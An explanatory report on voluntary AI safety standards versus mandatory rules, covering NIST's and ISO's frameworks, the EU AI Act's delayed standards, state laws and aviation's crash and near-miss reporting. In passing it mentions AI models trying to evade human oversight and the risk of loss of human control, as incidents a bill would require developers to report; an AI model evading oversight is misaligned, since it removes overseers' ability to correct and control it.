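# Voluntary standards and learning from failures as alternatives to mandatory AI safety rules

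## What is proposed, and what it would replace

AI safety policy covers the steps that companies and governments take to keep AI systems from causing harm, such as a wrong medical diagnosis or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. A legislature can make those steps compulsory. Some policy writers and companies would instead have technical experts write down good practice, companies adopt it by choice, and a public system gather reports of failures so that the practice improves. They propose this as a substitute for most, but not all, binding rules on AI.

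A *voluntary standard* is a published specification or practice that companies are not legally required to follow. A *mandatory rule* is a legal duty, and those who break it can face a penalty or a legal order.

### Standards and a record of failures

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has argued in a series of papers for voluntary standards and learning from failures instead of mandatory AI safety rules. Omaar (2025), writing for the Center to the White House offices preparing an AI Action Plan, presented the two together.

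The first half of the proposal is voluntary standards. Omaar asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and shift its focus to measuring how AI systems perform after release. The institute does not make law, but it would publish evaluation methods and free testing tools that companies and lawmakers could adopt. Omaar contrasted this with SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required developers to predict a model's harms before training began. Omaar thought this requirement unworkable because the risk depends on how people use a system as well as on how a company builds it. NIST already had a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary charged the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with helping industry develop voluntary standards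 in June 2025.

The second half of the proposal is to record what goes wrong. In *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, Castro asked Congress in April 2024 to have the institute build two national databases. The first would record incidents. Hospitals, carmakers and others would often report to the agency they already deal with, which would note whether AI was the cause. The institute would then standardise and pool the entries to reveal patterns across sectors. The second database would list vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a model that could later lead to harm. It would be based on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which has given software flaws a shared naming system since 1999 and now has hundreds of partner organisations in 40 countries. The patterns would inform testing methods, research priorities and, in time, policy. Omaar presented all this as the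 alternative to "restrictive regulations that could stifle AI progress".

Castro models the incident database on the work of two regulators, the Food and Drug Administration, which monitors drugs and medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which tracks car defects. The law requires manufacturers to send both agencies certain reports. Castro proposes similar record-keeping but says little about the legal powers that help the agencies get the information they record.

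From here on, *incident* means an event in which a system caused harm or behaved in a way that could have caused it. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Castro would require reports only of tangible harm, which leaves a real gap because near misses would go unreported. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Definitions of an incident also vary. The EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the volunteer-run AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm.

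A *failure-learning body* is an organisation that collects or investigates failures to prevent repeats rather than to punish. The more modest kind is a database, which stores the reports people send in. An investigating body gathers evidence itself, as aviation's accident investigators do, and Omaar named the US one, the National Transportation Safety Board, as a model. The review *Beyond Training* (2026) treats the separation of such investigators from both airlines and regulators as essential, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A database inside NIST would be separate from industry, and NIST is not a regulator, but Castro's plan gives the database no investigators.

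Congress has so far produced only bills. ITIF backed the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), which was milder than Castro's plan. It would have directed NIST to add AI weaknesses to the existing vulnerability database and to convene interested groups to *consider* a voluntary incident-tracking process, with a report due within three years and no new enforcement power. AGORA's entry for the bill lists it as defunct. A successor introduced in June 2026 would have NIST actually set up a voluntary programme and support a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summary.

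### Compulsory reports, free practice

Rules range from voluntary to mandatory, and a single scheme can be stricter about some duties than others. One example is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models pose significant risks. The developer of such a model would have seven days to report incidents such as the model trying to evade human oversight, or someone making a credible attempt to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers would also have to report near misses, where only luck or an outsider prevented an incident. A developer that failed to report would risk a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

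But the bill does not require any safety practices. A developer could ignore every published standard and still comply, as long as it reported on time. The bill also makes reporting largely *non-punitive*, meaning that those who report are protected from some or all penalties. No government could use the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. Courts could still hold the developer liable based on evidence from other sources.

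The European Union mixes the two in another way. Its AI Act legally requires providers of the largest models to report incidents, but the Code of Practice on how to comply is formally voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and has told them they can count on "increased trust". The code carries considerable weight because following it is the easiest way to comply with the Act.

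A *self-regulatory body* falls between voluntary standards and mandatory rules. It is an industry organisation that sets rules for its members and checks their compliance, with or without government supervision. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord that leading AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 as a path towards this kind of self-regulation.

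The proposal's proponents classify part of it as regulation. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro 2024) sorts 28 worries about AI by the response each deserves and puts only four under "AI-specific regulation". One of the four is safety risk from failing systems, and the regulation the paper recommends for it is the pair of databases.

### The case for leaving practice voluntary

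AI changes quickly, so rules written for it can soon be out of date. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, an essay from about 2020, points out that a US agency often needs more than a year to turn a proposed rule into a final one, and that no agency could hire enough people to oversee every use of AI. A voluntary standard can change without a vote in Congress. The engineers who wrote the Wi-Fi standard, for example, revised it for decades as the technology improved. A statute that requires a particular test or technique may force companies to keep using it after a better one exists.

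CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, judges that technical expertise in AI is still concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Omaar and Castro add that neither businesses nor regulators yet know the best way to test whether an AI system is safe. A law requiring testing would therefore have to either mandate a particular immature method or let companies decide what the testing involves. They also argue that companies already have reason to take care, since failures damage their brands and expose them to lawsuits, and that sectors such as medicine and transport already have safety regulators.

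The last argument is that fear discourages reporting. An engineer who expects a report to lead to a fine has a reason not to write it, and a company may withhold information to protect trade secrets. Governments therefore often protect those who report. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes limited immunity from enforcement for people who volunteer aviation safety reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection for AI firms that disclose near misses.

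The argument from fear supports protecting people who report, but a law can protect them and still require the report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that European aviation law does this, with both compulsory and voluntary channels and identities removed from reports in both. The argument from ignorance is a reason not to prescribe methods, but it is also a reason to make companies disclose what only they know. On speed, the Brookings essay concedes that standards can also take years to write. It prefers regulation where failures kill people and products develop slowly, and voluntary measures where software moves fast and the stakes are lower. This does not settle which approach suits the most capable AI models, which are both high-stakes and fast-moving.

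### The case for binding rules

Suppose one developer spends three extra months on safety tests and its rivals do not. It alone loses customers and its lead, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses how much computing power to put into making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's odds of winning but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each lab weighs only its own share of that danger.

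In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs pass through the critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, chosen to suit the labs jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario, and the results shift with the assumptions, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the model does establish a mechanism by which labs that fully understand the danger still go too fast, and it shows the need for a rule that covers everyone. A pact among all the labs could in principle supply that rule, but without penalties each lab would still have the same reason to go too fast and break it.

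People behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to the opponent's last move. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The game is much simpler than the situation of a company with a board and lawyers, but, as in the model, a rival's conduct changes how much a player loses by being cautious.

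A second objection is that learning from failure itself requires failures that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to study, with enough time between them to change the practice. Gan's scenario assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of its 18 months, which would leave almost no time to turn an early warning into a better standard. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, accordingly aim their rules at cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, and at harms that cannot easily be corrected. The objection is much weaker for a biased hiring tool, since thousands of cases can accumulate without catastrophe.

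Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose which facts to disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases hold only what the press has reported or someone has volunteered. In a review of other sectors, CSET, a centre at Georgetown, found that voluntary reporting in medicine had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. That finding supports the case in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* for compulsory reports of certain incidents alongside voluntary ones.

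Beier and MacCarthy would go well beyond reporting and require a government licence for every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems. Independent auditors would check each model against standards from a neutral body such as NIST, and serious breaches would bring civil or criminal penalties. Their plan depends on good standards as much as Castro's does, because a licence could certify very little if nobody knows how to test a model reliably.

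### Trying a practice first and legislating later

The mixed position treats voluntary practice as a trial. Companies test methods and drop those that fail, and legislators then write the ones that worked into law. The Brookings essay recommends this sequence and gives Wi-Fi as an example. Engineers developed a faster version of the standard, and in 2020 the Federal Communications Commission opened new radio spectrum so that devices could use it fully. This is an easy case because the decision gave companies something they wanted, whereas a safety law usually makes laggards pay for measures they have avoided.

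The proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) is a closer fit. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. ARI would have the federal government require each framework to meet minimum standards, though companies would still write the frameworks themselves.

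The Center for Data Innovation has moved some way in this direction. In March 2026 its director was still warning against "regulating from a place of fear" in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (Castro, 2026). By June the Center was calling transparency requirements and independent audits by licensed verifiers "the right building blocks" of a federal law in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026). The remaining dispute is narrower than the slogans suggest. It is about how much the law should require beyond disclosure and auditing, and who decides when a trial has run long enough.

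### How to tell whether a regime changed anything

Each side points to industries where its preferred method seems to have worked. Judging such a claim requires knowing what companies would have done without that method, which nobody can observe directly.

Comparing members with non-members can make a voluntary standard look effective even when it has changed nothing. Suppose ten careful AI developers have 2 serious incidents a year each, and ten careless ones have 6 each. Eight careful companies and two careless ones join a voluntary standard, and no company changes its behavior. Members then average 2.8 incidents a year (eight times 2 plus two times 6, divided by ten), and non-members average 5.2. The standard's organizers can truthfully advertise that members have 46 percent fewer incidents, although the standard caused none of the difference. This is the *selection effect*, the error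 of crediting a standard with good conduct when it mainly attracted companies that already behaved well.

A before-and-after comparison removes that error, because it sets each company against its own past. It lets in another. Say that better tools cut every developer's incidents by a quarter in the year after the scheme starts:

| Average incidents per company | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
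| Members | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Non-members | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Members and non-members both improved by a quarter, so the members' improvement alone does not show that the standard worked. A better test is whether members improved more than non-members over the same period. If the members' figure had fallen to 1.4, half its old level, the extra fall would be some evidence that the standard had an effect.

If companies that join a voluntary standard behave better, this would not prove that the standard works, because the improvement may be partly due to the *threat of regulation*, the prospect of a binding rule if voluntary action fails. When a legislature is debating a strict bill, the whole industry may improve its conduct, or members may improve most if they joined to prevent the bill from passing. One check is whether the good conduct lasts once the threat has gone.

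Incident counts can be misleading because a reporting scheme that works brings more failures to light. Its members can therefore look worse in the same year they become safer. Deaths, injuries and other harms that outsiders record are more reliable measures, where they exist.

Frontier AI is hard to study by any of these methods. There are few companies, and most of the leading ones join the same pledges, so there is hardly anyone to compare them with. The models also change so much from year to year that a company's past is a poor guide to what it would have done without the pledge. Researchers have mostly scored whether companies keep their promises instead. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rates companies on how far their public actions match what they pledged in 2023. A high score shows that a company visibly does what it promised, but it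 may have been doing so before it made the pledge.

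## How voluntary AI standards are made and what gives them force

The two general AI standards that US state laws most often cite by name are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST published its framework in January 2023, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published theirs that December. Both standards describe how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems, but neither sets a level of safety that a model has to reach.

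### One risk through NIST's framework

The framework has four functions. *Govern* covers who is responsible and how much risk the organisation will accept. *Map* covers what the system is for and what could go wrong, *measure* covers testing, and *manage* covers what to do about the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 72 recommended outcomes.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read patients' messages and pass the urgent ones to a nurse. The risk is that the model overlooks a heart attack. Under *govern*, the hospital makes a senior executive responsible for the system, plans for a failure at the model's supplier, and decides what rate of missed emergencies it can tolerate, say 1 in 200 urgent messages.

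Under *map*, staff write down who will send the messages, what the model is likely to misunderstand and who will check its output. They use past incidents and advice from outsiders to estimate how likely a miss is and how much harm it would do. Someone points out that many patients write in a second language.

Under *measure*, the hospital tests the model on realistic messages, with help from people who did not build it. The model misses 1 in 250 urgent messages overall, which is within the limit, but it misses 1 in 40 urgent messages from second-language writers. The hospital also records what it could not test, such as whether nurses will gradually stop checking messages the model marks as routine.

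Under *manage*, the hospital decides whether to go ahead. NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The hospital might send all messages that patients write in a second language to a nurse and keep a way to switch the model off.

The exercise was useful because it revealed the second-language problem, which wasn't visible in the overall figure. But the hospital chose its own limit of 1 in 200, and another hospital could accept 1 in 20 and still follow every step. NIST also lets users apply only the outcomes that suit them, so two companies can truthfully claim to use the framework while doing very different things. In December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for comment, the "Super Intelligence" Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions.

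### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, but it sets requirements that an outsider can check. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and how staff can raise concerns, and the company must justify leaving any out.

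The certifier is usually a private firm that the company pays. Its auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. They might pick one system, ask for its impact assessment and check that the designated manager approved it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year, and it covers only the parts of the business that the company put forward.

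The auditors do not test whether the model is dangerous. If a developer's policy is to check each new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, an auditor can confirm that the check took place and that a manager signed off on the result. The developer can still get its certificate even if the check was too easy to reveal what the model can do.

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes both documents as process standards, which tell organisations what steps to take, rather than outcome standards, which set a result that the system must achieve. Process standards are easier to verify but encourage box-ticking, while outcome standards can be hard to audit and open to gaming. Schiff notes that even the ISO/IEC documents on testing robustness and bias often set no numerical threshold.

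A certified process still has some value, because a company will struggle to fix a failure if nobody is responsible for the system or knows which version was running. Its value depends on the auditor, and Schiff warns that companies and auditors may both prefer simpler, lower standards. After workshops on how other industries handle this, CSET recommended a study to decide which bodies should accredit AI certifiers, so that different certifiers would judge companies consistently.

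### Who writes a standard

NIST wrote its framework itself in about 18 months, publishing drafts and taking comments. ISO/IEC 42001 came from an international committee whose members are countries. Companies, academics and campaigners take part through their national standards body, which sets its own rules on who may join.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) favours private standards but criticises this arrangement. A civil society group without a place in its national body has little direct influence. It can apply for "liaison" status, but that carries limited voting rights. The finished text of ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, about $250.

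Committees work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group, so unanimity isn't required. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil society groups make up 15 percent of a committee and most of them object to a proposal. The other 85 percent could still declare a consensus if they had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. A rule requiring agreement within each group of participants would prevent this.

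Once the experts have a draft, the national bodies vote on it. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. According to ISO, the process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

Large companies can employ full-time standards staff, which few charities can afford. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies dominate official rulemaking too, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups. They add that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and so limit one another's influence. This is plausible when the dispute is over whose technology to use, but less so when a safety test would cost all of them money.

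A voluntary standard also has to attract adopters. In *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Micah Beck argues that it should therefore require no more than its goal demands. Beck's mathematical result, the Hourglass Theorem, implies that the more a common set of rules guarantees, the fewer environments can support it. Beck's examples are the Unix operating system and the internet's basic protocols, which spread widely because they required little. Minimal standards work well for compatibility, where everyone wants the same thing. But companies may disagree about the goal of a safety standard, and the least careful can decline to adopt a demanding one.

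### Europe's late standards

In the European Union, voluntary standards support a binding law, the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, but many of these requirements are general. *Harmonised standards* are meant to supply the detail. Regulators presume that a company that follows them meets the corresponding parts of the Act. A company may use another method, but then has to show that it complies.

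In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first draft released for public comment, on quality management, came out only in October 2025. That month the two organisations agreed to let late drafts skip the usual final vote, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Faster work left less room to scrutinise a process that was already hard to follow from outside. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in late November for more openness.

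The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them, largely because companies would have had to comply without the standards. The Council approved the amended law in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Duties for the eight listed areas of use moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Duties for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law now apply from August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed.

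People whom an AI system assesses for a job will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections because the technical committees were late. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed this problem without fixing it. The Commission can issue its own "common specifications" when standards are not ready, and in October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using them, along with firmer deadlines. It aims to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

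### How a voluntary standard gains force

The simplest way to give a voluntary standard force is to put it in a contract. A government can refuse to buy from companies that do not follow the standard, and a supplier that signs the contract then has a duty to its customer to follow it. For example, the US Defense Department's contracts require companies holding certain sensitive information to follow a NIST cybersecurity publication. Such requirements affect only companies that want the business, and the buyer has to check that suppliers comply.

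Courts can also give voluntary standards force. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and US judges often look at industry standards to decide what was reasonable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that NIST's framework may already carry legal weight for this reason. They also note that following common practice is not always enough. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner in breach of its duty of care for operating without a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise follow a weak industry standard and still lose in court.

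In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, Fryc states that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care. The decisions Fryc cites involve a school district and a cruise line, so they support the general principle but do not show a court applying an AI framework. Fryc also lists cases in which manufacturers met industry standards but still risked punitive damages, in one case because the manufacturer had resisted a safer design to save money.

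Lawyers are already advising clients with such cases in mind. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that a voluntary NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become the benchmark that regulators and plaintiffs use. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for deception if it falsely advertises its compliance.

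Insurers can add pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when a company ignores good practice. Kierans and colleagues describe research showing that insurers and credit-rating agencies in nuclear power increasingly look at how well an operator manages risk, beyond whether it meets the legal minimum. US law also limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI developers that obtain certification, which would give developers a strong reason to seek it. But victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap, so the certificate would have to prove more than good record-keeping.

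Legislatures can give a standard force directly, and Fryc found five states doing so in different ways:

| State law | Role of voluntary standards | What a company risks by ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Following NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent provides a legal defence | Losing the defence |
| California | Frontier developers must publish whether, and how far, they use recognised standards | Having to disclose it |
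| New York | Developers must disclose how they handle such standards | Having to disclose it |
| Montana | Users of AI in critical infrastructure need a risk framework that considers them | Breaking the law |
| Colorado, original act | Businesses using covered AI systems need a risk programme in line with NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, which also provides a defence | Breaking the law |

Texas keeps the standard optional but rewards those who follow it. Colorado's original act nearly made it compulsory, although a state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. California relies on public disclosure, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it does very little to follow standards.

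Bills in other states copied these models. Several in Illinois would have made frontier developers adopt a safety plan that takes outside standards into account, whereas California only requires them to publish their approach. Bills in Maryland and Vermont offered developers protection from product-liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice and send the state attorney general a data sheet on its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Most of the bills do not specify which standards count. A New York bill on automated decisions would let the attorney general name standards that qualify alongside NIST's.

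The content of a standard matters much more when following it gives companies legal protection. A weak standard that protects companies from lawsuits could leave the public worse off than no standard, because companies would have less reason to take care. The Maryland and Vermont bills reduce this danger by calling for test results from developers as well as a written policy.

### Are private standards the best attainable option?

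Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, make the fullest case that they are. They call private standards a "second-best" solution. An ideal system would be expert, quick, democratic and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict, so Mueller and Yoo compare standards with regulation as it works in practice.

They expect standards to do better partly because companies can try rival ones and keep the one that works, as when Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for home networks. Standards also cross borders easily. Like the think tanks, Mueller and Yoo add that industry has the expertise, since a new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 there. They also argue that law changes too slowly. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act around single-purpose systems, then had to rework it when ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained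 with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within months of its veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western systems with much less computing power.

Companies may ignore a voluntary standard that costs them money. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards, such as those against bias, may bring a company no quick benefit. For these, they rely on outside pressure from existing law on negligence and discrimination, public anger at companies that choose weak standards, and above all the threat of regulation. They want governments to keep watching the industry and to remain willing to step in.

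To make a believable threat, regulators must be able to recognise a bad standard, which takes the same expertise that Mueller and Yoo think governments lack. Lawsuits may not deter the worst harms either, because these could, as Kierans and colleagues point out, exceed any company's ability to pay.

The speed advantage of voluntary standards is also smaller than it looks. Mueller and Yoo admit that standards bodies recreate many of the delays of lawmaking in order to be seen as fair, and Europe's experience supports this. Much of their argument is against laws that prescribe a technique, so it does not apply to a law that requires only disclosure and audits.

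Measurement is the harder problem. Mueller and Yoo think a standard should turn a principle such as "be safe" into something an outsider can verify. Yet they reject regulation based on performance targets partly because AI's risks are hard to measure simply. A private committee writing an outcome standard would face the same difficulty.

Some ways to measure safety already exist for ordinary uses of AI. A hospital can count missed emergencies. AILuminate, a set of tests that Schiff describes, checks chat models for 12 types of hazard. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Exclusive data matters because a model may have been trained on the questions in a public test.

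Frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, are harder to measure. Developers do test for them, and can, for example, count how many simulated computer networks a model breaks into. But a low score may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model, and the score can change after release if someone gives the model better tools or more time to reason. It is also hard to estimate the chance of a real disaster from a count of simulated break-ins. NIST's framework tells users to document the risks they cannot measure, so a developer can follow it without knowing whether its model is safe.

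Mueller and Yoo themselves warn against standardising too early. In the 1980s many governments backed an elaborate ISO plan for computer networks, which lost to internet protocols that engineers had already built and tested. They note that a premature AI safety standard could be worse than a failure, because it might create an illusion of safety. A standard for frontier AI could usefully specify which dangers to test for, how to record the tests and what to disclose about them. The science does not support a pass mark that certifies a model as safe.

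### Whether adopters act differently

Adopters of NIST's framework are hard to count because NIST issues no certificates and companies can use as much or as little of the framework as they like. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are easier to trace. Anthropic, for instance, announced that it had one in January 2025. But a company with a large compliance department may need to change very little to qualify, so selection effects are a serious problem when using certificates to judge whether the standard changes companies' practices.

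There is little direct evidence that these standards change what AI companies do. Mueller and Yoo's examples of success come mainly from internet and wireless technology, where a company that ignored the common standard would have made products that did not connect to anyone else's. Their evidence that the threat of regulation changes companies' behavior is a 2000 study of American companies' toxic emissions, which found that emissions fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups, where new rules were presumably more likely. This supports the effect of the threat, but the threat would apply equally to companies that had adopted no standard.

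A convincing study would look for decisions that changed, such as a company delaying a release because of an audit. Researchers have come closer to such a study with workplace-safety certificates, because employers keep records of injuries.

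## How aviation learns from crashes and near misses

People who want the AI industry to learn from its failures often point to aviation. Omaar, for example, named the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. In the United States, the NTSB investigates crashes, the space agency NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and close calls, and airlines pool their flight data with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of these three agencies, only the FAA, which regulates airlines, can order them to change anything.

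### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. In 1974 it made the agency independent and authorised it to judge how well other government bodies protect travellers. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) gives a total of about 153,000 investigations into US aviation accidents and incidents. The agency had 416 employees in September 2025.

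NTSB investigations don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose. The law requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, and to preserve the wreckage and recordings. Investigators can enter premises, take parts away for testing, and subpoena documents and witnesses. FAA rules also require airliners to carry flight data and cockpit sound recorders.

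Companies still do much of the technical work. The NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturers and the unions to join as "parties" if they have useful expertise, and the FAA is entitled to take part. Their specialists help examine the wreckage and can propose findings, but the NTSB excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. Sometimes only the manufacturer knows how a part works, so the NTSB needs its help, but this also involves people whose employers would like the blame to fall elsewhere. Including the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union in the same inquiry partly offsets this, because each has a reason to challenge the others.

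The NTSB's five-seat board then votes on the findings, the *probable cause* and the recommendations. The probable cause is the board's explanation of why the accident happened, and it can include several failures by different organisations. It does not settle who must pay damages, and federal law bars people suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, although they can use the investigators' factual records.

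Non-fatal accidents can get the same kind of investigation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, investigators found that the plane had left the manufacturer without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The inquiry took 17 months.

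### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB can't regulate or punish. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, can refuse an NTSB recommendation, but it must respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then grades the response and publishes the grade.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued 15,682 recommendations across all forms of transport and has long said that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of them. That is impressive for an agency without enforcement powers, but a new training slide counts as much as new equipment for thousands of aircraft, and some recipients would have made the change anyway. The record is much weaker for the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people. Of the 25 recommendations that followed, the NTSB closed 10 because the FAA's response was unacceptable, and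 another was still open 17 years later, so at most 14 were resolved to the board's satisfaction.

In a smaller case, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use two 2015 midair collisions as examples when training controllers. All three companies did so. The FAA replied that it already gave suitable training, took until 2022 to hand over all the material, and then said it did not intend to add the crashes. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2023, judging the FAA's response unacceptable. The FAA had defended its training partly by saying that it taught controllers a method called threat and error management. None of the controllers interviewed at Washington's Reagan National Airport after the 2025 collision there recognised the term, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

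### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can use it.

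NASA's analysts first read each report for urgent hazards so they can alert whoever can fix them. They then combine reports of the same event, remove the names of people and companies, and remove or generalize dates, times and other details that could identify someone. The edited reports go into a public database. NASA cuts off the strip of the form with the reporter's name, stamps the date on it and returns it to the reporter.

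The strip matters because it is the reporter's proof. The FAA may not use the report itself in enforcement. If it learns of the violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they:

- sent the report within ten days;
- broke the rule by accident;
- have no other violation in the past five years.

The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the names still on them.

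NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to calculate incident rates, because reporting is voluntary and most of the accounts are unverified.

Many airlines also run their own confidential reporting programmes. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report and can arrange a correction. If the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it to discipline the employee who filed it. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

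### Pooling data before a crash

Two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA plane off New York, killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. Its specialists study one type of accident at a time, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground. They list measures that might have prevented past accidents, score each one for effectiveness and feasibility, and ask members to adopt the best.

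The team reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The fall was real, but the team can't take credit for all of it. One of the most useful measures, equipment that warns pilots of high ground ahead, was made compulsory by the FAA in 2000, with a 2005 deadline for airlines to install it. Airlines were also retiring older planes, accident rates had been falling for decades, and the effort began just after an unusually deadly year. Nearly all the large airlines took part, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members. Still, between the Colgan crash in 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a major US passenger airline or its regional partners killed more than one person.

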